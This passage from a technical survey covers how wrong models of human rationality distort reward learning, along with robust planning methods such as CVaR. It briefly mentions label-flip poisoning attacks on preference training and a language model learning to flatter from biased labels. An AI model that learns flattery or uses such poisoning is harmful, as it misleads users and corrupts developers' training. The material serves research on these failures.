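The collapse under a fixed β follows from the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model can score the two answers to a question freely, it scores the correct one higher only if the labels for that answer have a larger total β than the labels against it. With equal β values, three biased labels always outweigh one correct label. If the correct label has a β of 0.95 and each biased label 0.05, the fitted score of the correct answer is 2.6 units higher. A random β for each question also failed, which is unsurprising because all the labels on a question still had the same weight.

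Because β depends on which answer the annotator chose, the formula no longer describes how a person chooses. In the example just given, it assigns a probability of 92% to choosing the correct answer and 47% to choosing the biased one, which add up to 139%. The method is better understood as a rule for giving less weight to suspect labels, which the judge identifies. When the researchers let β depend only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, accuracy on their smaller dataset was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. When β depended only on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%.

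On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, the main version of the method scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed or random β. Its lead of about eight points over the untrained model was not statistically significant. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on the larger dataset. Training did not significantly change Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness.

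No human annotators took part, so the results do not show how often real labels are biased in this way. The method also needs some correct answers in advance. Horter and colleagues used them to choose k and θ. They also used 20 examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, so that they could reverse its verdicts. Even then, the gains were larger where the judge was more accurate. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method beat the fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. A judge that shares the annotators' bias would therefore help little.

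Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide what is true despite people's explicit feedback. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, which has a right answer. It is weaker for a choice between a blunt answer and a gentle one, because the language model could dismiss a sincere preference as a bias and nobody could check.

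### A separate β for each kind of feedback

A robot may learn from demonstrations, comparisons and presses of a stop button, and people may find some of these kinds of feedback much harder to give than others. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β for each kind by asking people to pursue a reward function the researchers had chosen.

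In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Differences this large can reverse an inference. Suppose three choices in a demonstration favour A, one comparison favours B, and an observer wants to know which is worth one unit more. If the observer assumes β = 1 for everything, the odds are 7.4 to 1 for A. With the correct values, they are about 16,000 to 1 for B.

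Ghosal and colleagues simulated people in grid worlds with 1,000 candidate reward functions. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better decisions than the default of 1, and nearly matched the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, which Bajgar and colleagues also found. Ghosal and colleagues proved why this happens. If a person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β. But if the person picks a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β grows. The probability of picking an option worth one unit less is 27% at β = 1 and about 0.005% at β = 10, so an observer who assumes β = 10 will nearly rule out the true reward after one such mistake.

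Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, though usually much less than knowing the bias would have. It did not help when they were optimistic. When a simulated person was extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann-rational model fitted the behaviour closely and the fitted β hardly varied between tasks, but the inferred rewards were still poor because nearly every candidate reward fitted the behaviour equally well.

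The fitted β also affects which question a robot should ask next. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a reliable person, but comparisons were better with an erratic one, because a comparison limits the person to two options that the robot chose to be informative. In a study with seven people, the researchers deliberately made demonstrations awkward to give. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, made no difference for comparisons, and helped especially when the robot could choose between the two types of feedback. Seven people are too few to show how much β varies in general, and Ghosal and colleagues admit that it may be hard to get people to pursue a reward that is not their own.

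### What do people compare?

β describes how reliably people compare options, but an observer also has to know which quantity they are comparing. Researchers who train robots often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The usual assumption is that people compare the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain outcomes, this is

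regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward the person could still collect from a given point.

Suppose a delivery van loses one unit of reward per step, and people compare two clips of two steps each. The van drives towards its destination in the first clip and away from it in the second. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to return. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

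Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game like this and collected 1,812 comparisons. The average log loss per comparison was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model is clearly better, but neither is accurate. The typical probability given to people's actual answers was 54% under the summed-reward model and 57% under the regret model.

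The wrong model can also make the reward impossible to recover. When clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change which clip has the larger sum. Comparisons based on summed reward therefore can't distinguish a van that loses one unit per step from a van that gains one, even though the second van would get the most reward by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, given unlimited data. When they used comparisons made by people, both models led to near-optimal driving with large training sets, and the regret model did so more often with small ones.

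*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people compare options by regret but the observer assumes they compare them by summed reward. The observer then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. In the van example, a step towards the destination scores 0 and a step away scores −2, although the true reward for every step is −1. A machine that always takes the highest-scoring action will still drive to the destination, but the scores will be out of date as soon as a road closes.

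Training on single answers mostly avoids this problem. Two complete answers to the same prompt start from the same point and nothing follows either one, so the two models give the same result. The models can differ if annotators judge part of a long conversation or an unfinished task.

### Teaching people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's comparisons of clips fit the preference model an algorithm assumes. They showed one group each clip's summed reward or regret, trained a second group to work it out, and changed only the question for a third. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives the share of answers that matched each model, without and with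 the intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, comparing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's answers matched regret better than summed reward in every experiment. Pushing people towards summed reward worked each time. Training them to use regret had no effect in a new game, possibly because working out the regret tired them. Showing people the numbers is not practical outside an experiment, because the researcher must already know the reward.

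A better match usually led to a better inferred reward, but not always. When people were trained to compare sums in the original game, the summed-reward model learned poorly from their answers. The researchers traced this at least partly to the clips. Too few showed the van arriving, so the model could not learn whether each step had a positive or negative reward.

After the training, people rated how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret rule averaged 6.3 and the summed-reward rule 4.2, so people will follow a rule they only half accept. This is harmless when everyone has learned the same reward from the experimenter. But if annotators are expressing their own values, the same training might suppress part of what the developer wanted to learn, and these experiments could not have detected that.

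### Flipped labels

Another way to allow for error is to assume that a share ε of labels is reversed:

P(A reported) = (1 − ε) logistic(d) + ε logistic(−d)

Here d is the difference in value between A and B, with β = 1. This model belongs to the ε-contamination class, and its contamination must be the exact reverse of the Boltzmann probabilities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models the choices of language models with another member of the class, in which the contamination is a coin toss.

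For the person who took A seven times out of ten, an ε of 0.1 lowers the probability that they value A more from 0.982 to 0.957 with flips and to 0.972 with coin tosses. The full class allowed probabilities from 0.760 to 0.998. The restricted models change the probability less because, for any ε below one half, they move choice rates towards 50% but never past it. They therefore exclude the impatient person, who mostly takes A while valuing B more.

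Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on labels of which up to half were randomly flipped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a small model and when 33% were flipped for a larger one. The flip formula predicts a loss of about this size, since at ε = 0.16 a true difference of three units looks like 1.4. Yet flipping 10% of labels lowered the small model's ranking accuracy on test pairs by less than one percentage point, so a developer who watches only accuracy would probably miss the damage.

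Flipping labels did much more harm when the comparisons were close. With 30% of labels flipped, the small model's preference changed on 40% of pairs if the flips were on the closest comparisons, and on 23% if they were on the clearest. Real errors may well be concentrated on close calls too. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers, then showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many justified the choice they had not made. This suggests that many of the preferences were weakly held, though 91% is not an error rate for ordinary labelling, where nobody swaps the answers.

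Recent methods try to identify which labels are flipped instead of assuming the same flip rate for all of them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each comparison, ignores the label if that probability is one half, and reverses it if the probability is higher. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 (reversed) and 1 (trusted), and estimates the weights together with the language model's policy. The resulting model's quality did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it beat ordinary DPO trained on clean labels.

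They also proved that even if the true difference d is known and the label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for a flip based on one label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). This error rate is 27% for a difference of one unit and 5% for three, so no such test can reliably detect flips when the options are close, which is where Wu found that flips do the most harm.

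Reversing every label and every weight leaves the value of Luo and colleagues' objective unchanged. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. Their method chooses between the two solutions by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, and their guarantee requires that fit to point in roughly the right direction. With three biased labels for every correct one, as in Horter and colleagues' data, the fit would point the wrong way, and the method could treat the correct labels as errors.

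Flips can also be deliberate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who picks the labels whose reversal will do the most damage, which is closer to the worst case of an ε-contamination class. Its defence removes or downweights the comparisons with the greatest influence on training, but this may also discard informative labels that the attacker did not flip.

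### Testing the Bradley–Terry assumption

Repeated comparisons can refute the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B by odds of 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the model predicts that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) is part of a statistical literature on testing such predictions, and covers a wider family of models. Developers often collect only one label for each pair of answers, which is too few to check the odds for that pair.

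Groups of people can violate the prediction even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, as if everybody were indifferent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not reveal a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on how the developer samples and combines the labels. According to a proof cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers cannot identify the mix of preferences among annotators from comparisons of two answers and would need rankings of three or more.

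If annotators favour flattering answers against their own better judgement, as if flattery added one unit of reward, their choices still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The fitted reward then includes that extra unit, and a language model trained on it would learn to flatter.

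## Does a cautious policy protect against a wrong rationality model?

A machine that may have misread what someone wants could choose a policy that does tolerably well even under the less favorable candidate reward functions, rather than one that maximizes their average. This protects the person if their true reward function still has a meaningful share of the posterior, but it does little if a wrong rationality model has nearly ruled that function out, because the function then has too little weight to affect the plan.

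### Planning for the worst part of the posterior

Each reward function in the posterior gives a policy a different expected return, so uncertainty about the reward makes the return uncertain too. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, measure the risk by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst given share of cases. They use a formula that also works when the posterior consists of separate samples:

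CVaR = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)]

X is the return, and α = 0.95 selects the worst 5% of cases. The best σ is the return at the edge of that 5%, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it.

Suppose a machine can either wait or act on the belief that the person who chose A seven times out of ten values A more. Acting scores 1 if the belief is true and −10 if it is false, and waiting scores 0. At β = 1, the belief is false with probability 0.018. The worst 5% of cases for acting are therefore the 1.8% where it scores −10 and another 3.2% where it scores 1. The average over these cases, which is the CVaR of acting, is (1.8 × (−10) + 3.2 × 1) / 5, or −2.96. This is less than the 0 from waiting, so a machine that maximises CVaR waits.

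An older measure, value at risk, is the return at the edge of the worst 5%. Here that return is 1, because the failures are rarer than 5%, so a machine using this measure would act as if they could not happen. Brown and colleagues prefer CVaR partly for this reason. CVaR is also easier to optimise. Brown and colleagues turned the problem into a linear program and solved one with 3,600 states in about two minutes on an ordinary laptop.

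Their policy maximises a weighted sum:

λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1 the machine follows the best policy for the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir recommended. With λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the example at β = 1, acting has an expected return of 0.80 and a CVaR of −2.96, so the machine waits unless λ is above 0.79.

### What caution achieves with a sound posterior

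Brown and colleagues first tried their method on the problem of when a factory should replace the parts of ageing machines. Doing nothing was cheap on average but could be very expensive, especially for old machines. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and planned for the worst 1% of cases. The policy never replaced anything with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages of ageing and always replaced them in the last.

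In their other experiment, a demonstrator crossed a small grid while avoiding red squares, which left it unclear how bad red was. The policy optimized for the average reward took a short cut through red. A cautious policy avoided red completely when its return was measured relative to the demonstrator's. Both versions of the method had better average and worst-case returns than two earlier algorithms. However, the researchers scored every policy on the same posterior they had used for planning, so this comparison could not have detected a wrong posterior.

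*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement and tested it on known tasks. In one, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. It learned from only three comparisons between demonstrations, in which staying in the white area was correlated with good behaviour but was not the goal. A robot that planned cautiously collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 1.6 for one that used the same inference method but maximised the average inferred reward.

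In a second task, a robot arm had to reach a target near a region that the demonstrations never entered. The cautious arm averaged 1.7 steps per episode in that region, compared with 13.5 for the arm that followed the average reward, and the cautious arm spent slightly longer at the target. The gains are large, but for the rubbish task the researchers reported the value of λ that worked best, whereas someone deploying a robot would have to choose λ before seeing the results.

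The gains can also be small. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy in 100 random grid worlds, with β set correctly and returns scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100. Scores can exceed 100 under other rewards in the posterior. With accurate samples from the posterior, planning for the worst 10% of cases raised the CVaR from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the expected return from 112.1 to 107.7. The return under the true reward hardly changed, rising from 75.4 to 75.8. With their faster approximate posterior, caution lowered the expected return by 16.8 points and raised the CVaR by only 0.7.

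An earlier form of cautious planning shows most clearly where it helps. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward function for a robot while thinking only of grass, dirt and a target. The robot later meets lava. If it takes the written reward literally, it may drive straight through, because the designer never gave lava a penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence instead. A designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by their true values:

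P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The training environment has no lava, so rewards that penalise lava explain what the designer wrote just as well as rewards that ignore it. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. In tests where lava covered 5% of the map, robots that planned this way entered it less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This worked even when no sensor reading directly identified lava, though less well when the robot had to rely on a classifier trained only on the other terrains.

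No value of β would make this posterior confident about lava, because the evidence is unrelated to lava. But β can matter when the evidence is relevant and the robot misreads it. In one of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, β is the number of demonstrations the robot acts as if it had received. If the designer makes the same mistake about grass every time, a robot with a high β treats that mistake as strong evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independent errors, and they leave systematic errors to future work.

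### How overstating β removes the caution

The decision about A shows the effect of an overconfident likelihood. Waiting always has a value of 0, so the machine acts when the figure in the relevant column is positive.

| Assumed β | Probability of hypothesis A | Expected return from acting | CVaR of acting, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | −0.31 | −10 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.80 | −2.96 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.996 | 0.93 |

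Suppose the correct value is β = 1. A cautious machine waits if it assumes this value but acts if it assumes β = 2, with the switch at about β = 1.35. Changing λ does not make it wait at β = 2, because the expected return and CVaR of acting are both positive there, so any mixture of the two is also positive.

This happens because CVaR can increase an outcome's probability only by a limited factor. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes CVaR as a worst-case average over reweighted versions of the assumed distribution. When CVaR covers the worst 5% of cases, reweighting can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 20. At β = 1, the probability of hypothesis B can rise from 0.018 to 0.36, which is enough to make acting unattractive. At β = 2, it can rise only from 0.0003 to 0.007. A reward function that starts with zero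 probability stays at zero.

Over many choices, a wrong likelihood can shift the posterior odds by far more than a factor of 20. The impatient person from earlier values B more but takes A 70% of the time. A machine that assumes β = 1 and maximises expected return starts to act on A after about six choices at this rate. If it uses CVaR over the worst 5% instead, it starts after about fourteen. Planning for the worst 0.5% adds only about six more choices, as does each further tenfold reduction. After 1,000 choices, the posterior odds against the truth are around 10¹⁷⁴ to 1, so no usable level of caution would keep the machine from acting on A.

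So caution delays the mistake, which is sometimes enough. With only ten choices as evidence, the cautious machine that assumes β = 1 is right to wait for this impatient person. But it waits because it has little evidence, and more evidence of the same kind makes it less cautious.

The CVaR decision can also depend on where the designer puts the zero point of each reward function, a weakness that β does not cause. Suppose acting has a reward of 0 under both hypotheses. To keep the gap between the two options the same as before, waiting then has a reward of −1 if hypothesis A is true and 10 if it is false. The worst 5% of cases for waiting now average −1, compared with 0 for acting, so the machine acts at β = 1. It also acts at β = 0.5, even though the expected return there favours waiting.

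The person's choices cannot settle which outcome should have a value of zero, because they depend only on differences in value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. Setting the value of the training environment's average features to zero worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. Measuring each policy against the demonstrator, as Brown and colleagues did in one version, also removes the arbitrary constant, but the designer then has to be satisfied that the demonstrator is a sensible standard. For a machine that may interfere in someone's life, doing nothing is often a natural reference point, and the rest of the example keeps its value at 0.

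### Experiments that come close

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give an algorithm a wrong rationality model, let it plan with CVaR and measure the result under the true reward. Brown and colleagues briefly report that results were very similar over a range of β values, but also that a large β made the cautious policy copy all the demonstrator's actions, because the posterior no longer allowed for occasional slips. They support neither claim with figures for the policy's performance.

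In the closest experiment, Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the reward posterior to bound how much a policy might lose compared with the best one. The bound should exceed the loss in all but the worst 5% of the posterior. They tested it in 200 random grid worlds with demonstrators who took a random action 20% of the time. For β above 1 and up to 10, the bound was nearly always higher than the true loss. At β = 50 it was often too low, because the algorithm treated the demonstrator's random actions as deliberate.

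A designer who used that bound to decide whether a robot was safe to deploy would sometimes approve a policy that lost more than the bound allowed. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so β = 50 was not an unusual choice. The test covers only random slips, not impatience or false beliefs.

One result from Bajgar and colleagues suggests that caution can help even with a bad posterior. They ran an older approximate method whose posterior was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. A policy based on the average of this posterior scored −22.2 under the true reward, worse than acting at random, while the cautious policy scored 36.7. The overconfidence came from the approximation, since β was correct, but a wrong likelihood could produce a similarly narrow posterior.

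The reweighting argument suggests that this happened because the posterior, though too narrow, still gave the true reward enough weight in many states to affect a cautious planner's choices. Caution can therefore compensate for moderate overconfidence, as in the example where β is only slightly too high, but not for a posterior that has become narrow around the wrong preference.

### Averaging over rationality models

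The observer can assign prior probabilities to several values of β instead of assuming one. Suppose 0.5, 1 and 2 are equally likely at first. After the ten choices, the probability of β = 2 falls to 0.14, since a person that reliable would seldom take the worse option three times. The overall probability of hypothesis A is 0.941. Acting has an expected return of 0.35, but the CVaR over the worst 5% is −10, so the cautious machine waits. Most of the remaining doubt about A comes from β = 0.5, which the machine would have ignored if it had assumed β = 2.

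Robotics researchers have used this approach to detect when a model of a person is failing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot that infers β together with the reward and averages over β when it plans. If none of the rewards it considers explains a correction well, β falls and the robot learns less from that correction. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) applies the same idea to predicting where people will walk. Inferring β made little difference when people moved as the model predicted. When they had a goal or avoided an obstacle that was missing from the robot's model, inferring β gave safer and more efficient paths than two fixed values of β did.

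Relying completely on a model of human behaviour can be dangerous. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) simulated a robot car sharing a roundabout with a distracted driver. A safety planner that relied completely on the car's model of the driver had a collision rate of 25%, because the model left out some of the driver's actual movements.

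These robots detect the problem because people do something the model predicts badly. The impatient person's choices don't reveal it, because the Boltzmann-rational model can fit a 70% choice rate exactly. With the three values of β above, 1,000 choices at this rate reduce the probability of hypothesis B to less than one in 10⁹¹, so the cautious machine acts.

Including the impatient person as a separate explanation works better. If that explanation has a prior probability of 0.1, acting has an expected return of −1.17 after ten choices and −6.8 after 1,000, so even a machine without special caution waits.

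CVaR makes a real difference once the model includes the right explanation. After a hundred choices, 70 of them for A, a machine that maximises expected return waits only if the prior probability of impatience was at least 3.8%. With CVaR over the worst 5%, 0.18% is enough. The designer therefore has to think of impatience as a possible explanation, but does not have to judge its probability precisely. This is more practical because an approximate model of a bias often works nearly as well as the exact one, as Chan and colleagues found.

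### Choosing by the worst expected return

If the designer cannot give the rival models sensible probabilities, the machine can work with a class of them. It finds each option's lowest expected return under any member of the class, then picks the option whose lowest return is highest. Löhr and colleagues, following earlier statisticians, call this rule Γ-maximin. In the running example, the machine acts only if the lower probability of hypothesis A is above 10/11, or about 0.909.

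With the contamination ranges derived earlier for β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the decision depends on what the designer doubts:

| What may be contaminated | Lower probability of hypothesis A | Lowest expected return from acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior over the two rewards | 0.978 | 0.76 | Act |
| Choice probabilities, same contamination at every choice | 0.929 | 0.22 | Act |
| Choice probabilities, contamination free to change | 0.760 | −1.64 | Wait |
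| Joint prior, planners with a fixed chance of taking A | 0.803 | −1.17 | Wait |
| Joint prior, any planner | 0.01 | −9.9 | Wait |

Contaminating the choice probabilities also partly protects against a wrong β, if ε is large enough. At β = 2 with ε = 0.1 and contamination free to change, the lower probability is 0.954 and the machine still acts. It waits once ε reaches about 0.12, but the difference between 0.1 and 0.12 is too small for anyone to measure.

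A designer can combine the two kinds of caution. Löhr and colleagues argue that using a set of distributions protects against not knowing the right one, while CVaR protects against bad outcomes once a distribution is given, and that neither is enough alone. The example supports this. At β = 2, CVaR over the worst 5% gives acting a value of 0.93, and the worst expected return at ε = 0.1 is 0.49, so the machine acts under either rule alone. The CVaR under the least favourable distribution in the class is −9.1, so a machine that uses it waits.

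To predict labels, Löhr and colleagues build their sets of distributions from data. A set includes every distribution that explains similar training examples almost as well as the best one does. Its size, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is inversely proportional to the amount of evidence from similar examples. If the designer admits any distribution that explains the data at least a tenth as well as the best, the divergence limit is 0.23 with ten similar examples and 0.0023 with a thousand.

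That is sensible for labels, which the machine can eventually observe. For values, the class must include different planners as well as different choice rates, because observing more choices does not reveal the planner. Contaminating only the choice probabilities by a tenth does not protect the impatient person for long. Once the person has chosen A 700 times in a thousand, even the lowest log odds for hypothesis A are about 115, and the machine acts.

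### Is worst-case choice too timid?

Critics of worst-case choice object that the machine can nearly always find some bad possibility, so it will do nothing useful. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. The last row of the table shows an extreme case, in which any planner might be the right one and the machine would not act on A however many choices it observed.

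Planning for the worst reward does not always lead to safe behaviour either. Brown and Niekum ranked three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. One policy avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. A bound based on the worst conceivable reward rated the safe policy as the riskiest, with a possible loss of 5.51, against 4.11 for the policy that tried to hit other cars. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so the safe policy's preference for the right lane raised its bound. A bound based on the reward posterior ranked the three policies correctly.

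This is a good argument for weighing reward functions by how well they explain behaviour, but the weights are only as good as the rationality model. A compromise is to keep the probabilities within each rationality model and apply the worst case only across the models. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division, using an agent that averages over uncertainties for which it has reasonable probabilities and takes the worst case over the rest.

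The agent repeatedly chose between two options, one of which gave a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, that option also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 units. The worst-case agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world. The researchers compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent that sometimes had the wrong prior. The table shows regret, the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

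| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Worst-case | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The objection is correct that caution increases regret in mostly safe worlds, where the worst-case agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent with the correct prior. But this regret was small compared with the regret from a badly wrong prior in risky worlds. Whether the worst-case rule is worth using therefore depends on the stakes and on how far the designer trusts the prior. The experiment used simple, invented choices, and the rule protected the agent only because the researchers had included the risky worlds among its hypotheses.

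A designer can also make the policy less timid by choosing a smaller class. In the running example, with β = 1 and contamination that can change at every choice, the machine acts if ε is below about 0.06. But without evidence that ε is that small, choosing a smaller class brings back the confidence in the rationality model that the class was meant to guard against.

A machine can also ask for more information while it waits. Brown and Niekum suggest that a robot should ask for more demonstrations when its possible loss is too high, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. In the running example, a reliable answer would save the machine from a loss of 10 whenever hypothesis A is false. At β = 1, a machine that maximises expected return would give up as much as 0.18 units of return for that answer. At β = 2 it would give up only 0.003, so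 overstating β also removes most of the reason to ask.

If the same machine put a tenth of its prior on impatience, it would give up as much as 0.80 units. It could offer the person a choice between two known rewards, a smaller one now and a larger one later, to help find out how impatient they are.
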